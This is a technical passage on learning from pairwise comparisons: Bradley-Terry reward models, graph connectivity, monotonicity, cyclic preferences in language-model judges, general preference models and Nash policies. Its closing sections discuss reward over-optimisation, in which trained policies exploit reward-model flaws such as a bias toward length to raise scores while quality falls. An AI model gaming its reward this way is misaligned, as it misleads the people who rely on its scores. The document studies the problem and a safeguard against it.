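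Another of their experiments resembles the problem with Rare cards. They simulated 64 items in two groups of 32 and compared items only across groups. With one comparison per permitted pair, λ is 32, while comparing all pairs once gives 64. But the first design uses only 1,024 comparisons and the second uses 2,016. If the two-group design also used 2,016, its λ would be 63, nearly the same as for all pairs. Leaving out all comparisons within a group therefore does little harm if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

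Strong cards are a harder case because they nearly always win. One comparison gives information about the gap between two cards in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely choice. This is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.0013 for a card that players take 99.87% of the time, about 190 times less. Indirect evidence also fails if preferences are cyclic. Players might choose A over common cards more often than they choose B over them, yet still prefer B to A, and no number of picks against common cards would reveal this.

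### Connectivity when options share a network

Algebraic connectivity treats each option's score as a separate number. In a network, learning about one option also changes the scores of others, which can link options that the data never connect. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues define a measure that takes this into account. For any two score functions f and g that the network can represent, let Δf and Δg be the gaps they give to a pair of options. The *connectivity* is the smallest possible value of

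average of (Δf − Δg)² / variance of (f − g)

The average is over the pairs compared in training, and the variance is over the test options within each context. If the measure is low, two score functions can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree widely on the test options. If each option has its own score and the test weights all options equally, the measure is proportional to the algebraic connectivity.

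Connectivity appears in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model puts in the right order. For any positive number k, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ P(true gap ≥ k) − D K / (k² × connectivity)

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least k. In the second term, D is a constant, and K grows with the network's flexibility and shrinks with the amount of data. The bound therefore guarantees high accuracy if most options are far apart in score and the training pairs constrain the scores well.

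For example, suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and D K is 0.001. The bound then guarantees 86% accuracy when the connectivity is 0.1, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when it is 0.01. The bound assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores that the network can represent.

In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues varied whether the rejected options tended to have high or low scores. Connectivity fell when this tendency was extreme in either direction, and accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, as we would expect from a worst-case measure.

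They then trained four versions of a linear scoring layer on embeddings from a fixed language model, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different preference dataset. They tested all four on answers from UltraFeedback, using another reward model to label the better answer in each pair.

| Training data | Learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
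| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, also gave the lowest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' focus on safety, since the test covers more general instructions. But SHP had the highest connectivity and gave lower accuracy than UltraFeedback, which they attribute to UltraFeedback's larger gaps. HH-RLHF also gave slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, despite having almost four times the connectivity and a slightly larger gap.

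Four datasets are too few to separate these influences. Connectivity also doesn't account for who judged the comparisons, so a dataset could do badly even with high connectivity if its judges disagree with the test's reward model. The absolute values are puzzling too, because training and test pairs with the same distribution have a connectivity of exactly 1 in the version of the measure used for this test, yet training on UltraFeedback gave about 0.0009. The measure depends on the worst direction in an embedding space with thousands of dimensions, so chance differences between samples may affect it greatly.

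### When the data contain only winners

The way people collect comparisons can also make the graph less connected. A common method for language models is to generate N answers, have a judge choose the best, and pair it with one of the others. Picking one item from a pack has the same form. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) showed that a larger N increases the gaps between scores but reduces connectivity.

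Suppose a language model produces ten different answers equally often. The winner comes from the worse five only if all N sampled answers do, which happens 25% of the time with N = 2 and 0.4% of the time with N = 8. With N = 8, the data therefore contain almost no comparisons between two poor answers. As N grows, the graph approaches a star, with the best answer in the middle and few links between the others.

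In simulations, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 worked as well as 8,192 with N = 2. Unlike in the simulations, the smaller N never did better than the larger one.

Drafting partly avoids the problem because packs shrink. Players take the strong cards early and later have to choose between weak ones. But by then they already hold many cards, so these choices provide little evidence of how weak cards rank for an empty deck.

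### When a favourable comparison lowers a score

Sharing features between options lets a model rank options that no one has compared, but it can also move scores in unexpected directions. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three options, whose fixed embeddings are a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1). The model learns one weight per coordinate and scores each option by the weighted sum of its coordinates.

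Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and a person now chooses a over b. The score of b is always twice that of a, so training can improve the fit only by reducing the first weight. One step of Bradley-Terry training with a step size of 0.4 reduces it to 0.25:

| Option | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| b | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Choosing a over b has reduced b's lead from 0.50 to 0.25, which is a change in the right direction. But a's score has also fallen, moving a from second place to last. The choice has therefore reversed the order of a and c, although nobody compared them.

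A model is *monotone* if a comparison in favour of an option never lowers that option's score. In a linear model with fixed embeddings, one training step on a new comparison that favours a over b raises the score of a only if the inner product of a with itself is larger than its inner product with b. In the example, these are 1 and 2, so the step lowers the score of a. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 would satisfy the condition for any two different options, but this does not guarantee monotonicity in a network whose embeddings also change during training.

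*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) reports the problem in six Llama language models trained with direct preference optimisation. After individual training steps, the score of the preferred answer sometimes fell and that of the rejected answer sometimes rose. The paper also proves a weaker guarantee for a wide class of models. If a model is at a well-defined minimum of its loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight does not lower the preferred option's score relative to the other's. The proof requires a smooth loss, so it does not cover the triplet loss.

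With graded comparisons, a judgement in favour of an option can still reduce its lead. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes a model that combines comparisons with ratings, in which a new comparison moves the gap between two options towards the reported value. If the model predicts a preference of 0.6 for b over c and a person reports 0.3, b's lead shrinks even though the person preferred b.

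Bradley-Terry models that learn a separate score for each option are monotone but cannot generalise, because with the usual penalty on large scores, an option that no one has compared gets a score of zero. Fageot and colleagues proved that some linear models are both monotone and able to generalise. In one of them, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. Choosing a video over one from another channel raises both parts, so the scores of other videos on the chosen video's channel rise too. If both videos come from the same channel, the channel's score cancels out and only their own scores change.

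Such guarantees depend on the embeddings. When Fageot and colleagues drew embeddings at random, few were monotone if there were many more options than dimensions. Giving each option an extra coordinate of its own made monotonicity much more likely.

### Checks before using a ranking

Engineers can look for unsupported rankings by training the same model several times with different initial weights. If A ranks above B in half the runs and below B in the others, the data do not determine their order. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the data do determine the order, because all the trained models may share a bias, such as one towards cards that appear more often.

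Testing on held-out pairs gives more direct evidence. Bertram and colleagues split their examples at random, so the same two cards could be compared in both the training and the test data. A stricter test would remove every comparison between certain pairs from training, then check how the model ranks them. Engineers could imitate the Rare cards more closely by removing all comparisons within a group of common cards and testing the model on those. This would still not test whether the model ranks Rare cards correctly, which would require asking players to choose between them.

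A published ranking can also include the number of direct comparisons between each pair of options. For the empty-deck ranking, this would show that Goblin Trashmaster is placed above Resplendent Angel even though the two were never directly compared. Connectivity can reveal broader weaknesses but is hard to compute for a large network. Pukdee and colleagues suggest computing it for a linear model first, because a more flexible model that includes the linear one cannot have higher connectivity.

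## Reward models for language models, with and without transitivity

A *reward model* is a network, trained on human comparisons between answers to the same prompt, that scores a language model's answers. It has the same structure as the drafting model. The prompt x is the context, the possible answers y are the options, and a score r(x, y) replaces the distance to the anchor. Each answer to a given prompt has a single score, so the proof for cards applies unchanged, and the reward model's preferences between those answers cannot form a cycle.

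Developers use a reward model's score either to pick the best of many generated answers or to train the language model to write answers that score highly. Both uses need a best answer, and a score guarantees that one exists, apart from ties.

In most reward models, a language model processes the prompt and one answer together, instead of embedding the prompt as a separate anchor, and a final layer turns the result into a number. An answer's embedding therefore changes with the prompt. A card's embedding stays the same across decks, and only the deck's anchor changes. The limits on how card rankings can vary between decks depend on those fixed embeddings, so they do not apply to these reward models.

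### Adding the criterion to the context

A *context-aware reward model* takes a judging criterion, z, as an additional input and returns a score r(x, z, y). The criterion might be "judge only the accuracy" or a description of the reader. The prompt and criterion together form the context, so preferences are transitive within each context but can differ between contexts.

Giving a reward model the criterion behind each comparison can remove an apparent cycle. Suppose people prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. The model can reproduce all three preferences because each depends on a different criterion.

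To choose an answer, we still have to combine the criteria, and the method matters. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the better answer is the one that wins on more criteria, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, which is a cycle. Adding up the scores with fixed weights gives each answer a single number, so no cycle is possible. With equal weights, all three answers tie at 6, and doubling the weight of accuracy gives the order A, C, B.

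*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using separate criteria makes judgements more consistent. A language model, Qwen3-14B, compared answers to 100 prompts using a checklist written for each prompt. Judging one checklist item at a time produced fewer cycles than judging the whole list at once. Some cycles remained, so switching between items cannot explain all of them.

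### Anchors and baselines

A *baseline* is a fixed answer that a judge compares with every other answer. It differs from an anchor, which is the embedded context rather than an option. Comparison with a baseline also gives each answer a single number, its win rate against the baseline. Ranking answers by this number is transitive even if the judge's preferences are not, but a different baseline may give a different ranking.

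Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers rank in the same order against every baseline, because an answer's chance of beating any given baseline rises with the answer's score.

With a cycle, each baseline gives a different order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time:

| Baseline | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 70% | C, A, B |
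| B | 70% | 50% | 30% | A, B, C |
| C | 30% | 70% | 50% | B, C, A |

Different baselines can also give different orders when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, people chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 60%. Baseline B gives the order A, B, C, but baseline C puts B first, because B beats C more often than A does. Baselines are certain to give the same order only if strong stochastic transitivity holds.

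Leaderboards average win rates over many prompts, so a judge that is consistent on every prompt can still produce average win rates that form a cycle, just as consistent people can produce a majority cycle. If a leaderboard's ranking changes with the baseline, that does not prove the judge has cyclic preferences on any single prompt.

### How often language-model judges produce cycles

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. The judge reads two answers together and picks one, so nothing in its design prevents cycles. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, uses such a judge to compare each model's answers with those of one baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo.

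Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles on AlpacaEval's prompts for four sets of three models. Because judges often favour the answer in a particular position, the researchers presented each pair in both orders, twice each, and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of prompts, and the rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every set, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

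Position bias explains much of this non-transitivity. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. When a verdict reverses, averaging the two orders gives a score close to one half, so small incidental differences determine which answer is preferred. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on prompts where none of its verdicts depended on the order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

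The choice of baseline clearly affected the ranking. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, only four models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. The average win rates contained no cycle among any three models, but milder inconsistencies changed the rankings. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. Differences this small can make closely matched models swap places.

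As a remedy, they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, Kendall's tau between this ranking and one based on human votes was 0.863, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval's own ranking. For 20 models, these values correspond to agreement with the human ranking on 177 and 173 of the 190 pairs, respectively. The full tournament needs all 190 comparisons, while comparing each model with a single baseline needs 19. A cheaper version, which matches each new model against opponents of similar strength, performed almost as well.

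Later studies found that the rate of transitivity violations varies widely with the judge and the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 sets of three summaries per document. The table shows their results for coherence. An added column gives the share of documents that would contain a cycle if cycles occurred independently across these sets.

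| Judge | Sets of three that were cyclic | Documents with a cycle | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

A third or half of the documents can therefore contain a cycle even when few sets are cyclic. For Mistral, the cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 sets of three were cyclic, and the maximum possible with eight options is 20.

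Gupta and Kumar also removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. This improved agreement with human ratings for one judge, reduced it for another and left it unchanged for the other two. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise. The evidence for this is weak, because each change in agreement amounted to one pair out of 28 and there were few cycles to remove.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that, as they generated more answers per prompt, more prompts had a cycle and more had no answer that beat all the others. Some increase is inevitable. If a coin decided every comparison, there would be no overall winner 25% of the time with three answers and 94% of the time with eight. Whether there is an overall winner matters more for choosing an answer than whether there is a cycle, since a cycle among poor answers does not affect which one is best.

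### One noisy ranking or several

If a judge has one underlying ranking and makes random errors, a score is the right summary of its preferences, and any cycles result from those errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. Each model compared 50 items in all possible pairs on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life.

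In nearly every case, the choices departed further from strong stochastic transitivity than they would if they came from one ranking plus independent errors. The departures remained significant for every model and task when the wording of the question and the order of the items were held fixed.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. On this account, each answer from the model follows one consistent ranking, but the ranking varies from answer to answer.

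Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the different values of the many people whose writing and feedback shaped the model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for city sizes, where only one order is correct. Different rankings may also come from different mistakes or rules of thumb. In eight of the 28 model-task combinations, the estimate was a single ranking.

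All the judges in these studies are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, so current judges may be inconsistent at different rates. Good judges produced cycles too rarely to make scores useless, but the inconsistencies followed regular patterns, so they are not independent errors around one ranking.

### A model that can represent cycles

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues embeds each answer separately and compares two embeddings with a rotation, which lets it represent cycles. They trained it on about 80,000 comparisons with the same logistic loss as a Bradley-Terry model, but replaced the gap between two scores with the result of the rotation formula divided by 0.1. Embeddings have length 1, so without this division the log-odds would be confined to a narrow range. A separate part of the network takes only the prompt as input and sets a weight for each pair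 of coordinates.

Like an ordinary reward model, the general preference model needs only one pass through the network for each answer. Ordinary reward models therefore need less computation for scoring than pairwise models, but not less than the general preference model.

RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers. The table gives average accuracy for two base models:

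| Base model | Bradley-Terry | 2 coordinates | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

The gain is large for the small model and about one point for the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues also built datasets in which every preference belongs to a cycle. They took answers rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and used a different criterion for each comparison in a cycle. The general preference model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model reached between 50% and 63%. Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry results as similar to random guessing, but a model that gives each answer a single score can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the highest accuracy it could have reached was 67%.

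These datasets show that the model can learn cyclic preferences, but not that people have them. The cycles exist because the criterion changes between comparisons and the model does not receive it as input. A reward model that did receive it could reproduce every preference in the datasets with ordinary scores.

The same paper argues that cycles also occur under fixed criteria, using the example of three answers to a question about an arts centre. It gives separate plausible reasons for preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But the answers' ratings on the four criteria total 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, which ranks them C, A, B. The paper gets the cycle by supposing that different evaluators stress different qualities, so this is again a case of pooled judgements.

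### Do the gains come from cycles?

RewardBench does not test whether a model can represent cyclic preferences, because a scorer that gave every better answer a 1 and every worse answer a 0 would get every pair right. The general preference model's advantage on it must therefore come from something else that made learning easier, such as its extra outputs, the fixed length of its embeddings or the weights that depend on the prompt.

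Zhang and colleagues vary all three of these features in their ablations but always keep the rotation. A more direct test would remove only the rotation and instead compare each answer's embedding with an anchor computed from the prompt. The two models would then have similar capacity, but only the one with the rotation could represent cycles.

Results from training language models are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained language models against general preference models and Bradley-Terry reward models, using two training methods, two reward model sizes and three rounds of training. On AlpacaEval, the language models trained with the general preference model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers, which the judge tends to favour. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, those trained with Bradley-Terry rewards did better in 10 of the 12.

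In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with the same type of reward model. Their reward model has three *subspaces*, each a pair of coordinates with its own rotation. For each prompt, the method samples eight answers from the policy. In each subspace, it averages each answer's results against the other seven and rescales these averages so that all three subspaces have the same spread. It then adds each answer's three rescaled averages and trains the policy to produce the answers with the highest totals.

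Starting from Llama 3 8B, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval. The same kind of training with a Bradley-Terry reward reached 41.9%. The number of subspaces accounts for most of the difference:

| Subspaces | Win rate, 2B reward model | Win rate, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 51.1% | 56.5% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 56.2% |
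| 6 | 49.8% | 55.7% |

One subspace is enough to represent a cycle, but it made the larger reward model only about two points better than the Bradley-Terry reward. The big improvement came from adding subspaces and rescaling each one separately. Using one common scale for all three subspaces lowered the win rate to 52.3%.

The method also discards cycles before it updates the policy. It gives each answer one total, so the eight answers have a transitive ranking within their group. If three answers formed a perfect cycle, their averages would all be zero and they would not change the policy. Umer and colleagues did not test three ordinary scores, each rescaled in the same way. If that version performed as well, the benefit would come from measuring several qualities separately, not from cycles.

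*Back to Blackwell* comes closer to isolating the effect of a changing opponent. Its training method, PROSPER, finds the checklist item on which the policy does worst, then gives extra weight to the original model's answers that are hardest to beat on that item. In a simpler variant, the opponent is always the original model with its usual mix of answers, so each answer has a fixed win rate on each item, as in a comparison with a baseline.

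On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the original 7B model won 42.4%, the simpler variant 47.6% and the full method 49.2%. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval were 25.3%, 33.6% and 37.6%. The changing opponent therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement on Arena-Hard and about a third on AlpacaEval. Cycles may not explain all of that share, because harder opponents change what a policy learns even when preferences are transitive.

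### Choosing an answer when none is best

A model that can represent cycles needs another rule for choosing, because there may be no answer that beats all the others. One solution is to choose at random, with probabilities set by treating the choice as a game in which two players each pick an answer and a judge decides which is better. A *Nash policy*, also called a von Neumann winner, is a set of probabilities that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. One exists for any set of preferences. Munos and colleagues based Nash learning from human feedback on this idea.

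If two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. For a less even case, take the earlier example in which 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The Nash policy gives A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. Against an opponent who always answers A, it wins

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5

and the result is the same against B or C. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to how far the comparison between the other two departs from 50%. C has the largest share because A beats B so clearly.

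Another solution is to combine each option's results against all the others into one number. Airbnb's 2025 search ranker follows this principle when it orders listings. In the example, averaging the results gives the Borda counts, which rank the answers A, C, B. This rule always produces an order, but the order depends on which options are present. If we remove B, which ranks last, C moves ahead of A because 60% prefer C to A.

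The two rules can disagree even when one answer beats all the others. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C and 99% prefer B to C. The Nash policy always gives A, which wins both of its comparisons. Averaging favours B, whose average win rate is 74% to A's 51%. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the Nash policy picks an answer that wins every comparison, however narrowly, and the average takes the size of each majority into account.

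Random choice has a practical drawback, because two users with the same prompt may get different answers, and most people prefer some alternative to each of those answers. Choosing the answer with the highest score gives both users the same one, but when preferences form a cycle, a majority still prefers another answer to it.

Nash policies are also harder to reach by training. Zhang and colleagues' method repeatedly samples answers, compares them and makes the more successful ones more likely. They prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches a Nash policy, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The latest policy has no such guarantee, and when preferences form a cycle it can keep circling, favouring A, then C, then B. Their benchmark results are for policies from individual rounds, up to the third, rather than for the average.

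### Optimising against the score

Training a policy on a score makes the consequences of transitivity larger. The usual goal is to maximise the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. With complete freedom, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

A small β therefore turns small differences in score into near certainty.

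If people compare A with B twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs in the cycle of two-thirds majorities, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. These differences come only from how often people compared each pair. If the original model gave the three answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 would raise A's share to 75%. With β = 0.01, the policy would give A almost every time, although two thirds of people prefer C to A. Training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring answer even if the data do not support any answer as the best.

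A score can also mislead when people's preferences are perfectly transitive. The reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and a policy that optimises it tends to find answers whose scores are too high, a problem called *reward over-optimisation*. As training continues, the score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. Umer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to accidental patterns in the comparisons, such as a link between length and approval, which a policy can exploit by writing longer answers.

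A preference model that allows cycles can still produce a policy whose answers get longer and score worse. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the average answer from one policy trained with the larger general preference model grew from 2,115 to 3,249 tokens (pieces of words) between the second and third rounds. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.8% to 39.0%, and its score on MT-Bench, which a language model grades out of 10, fell from 8.13 to 7.54. The matching policy trained with Bradley-Terry rewards also lost more than a point on AlpacaEval, but its MT-Bench score hardly changed.

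Umer and colleagues added a safeguard that monitors how much each of the three subspaces contributes to the differences between answers. If one begins to dominate, the safeguard reduces its weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained the policy for five passes through the prompts, with and without the safeguard, and measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval after each pass:

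| Reward model | Safeguard | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2B | on | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8B | off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8B | on | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Without the safeguard, both policies peaked at the second pass and then declined, although their reward model could represent cycles. The safeguard largely prevented the decline, but it detects only an imbalance between the subspaces. If the reward model misjudges a quality in all of them, or has no subspace for it, the balance may look normal while the answers get worse. The win rates come from a GPT-4-Turbo judge that compares every policy with a single baseline, so they depend on the judge's biases and the choice of baseline.
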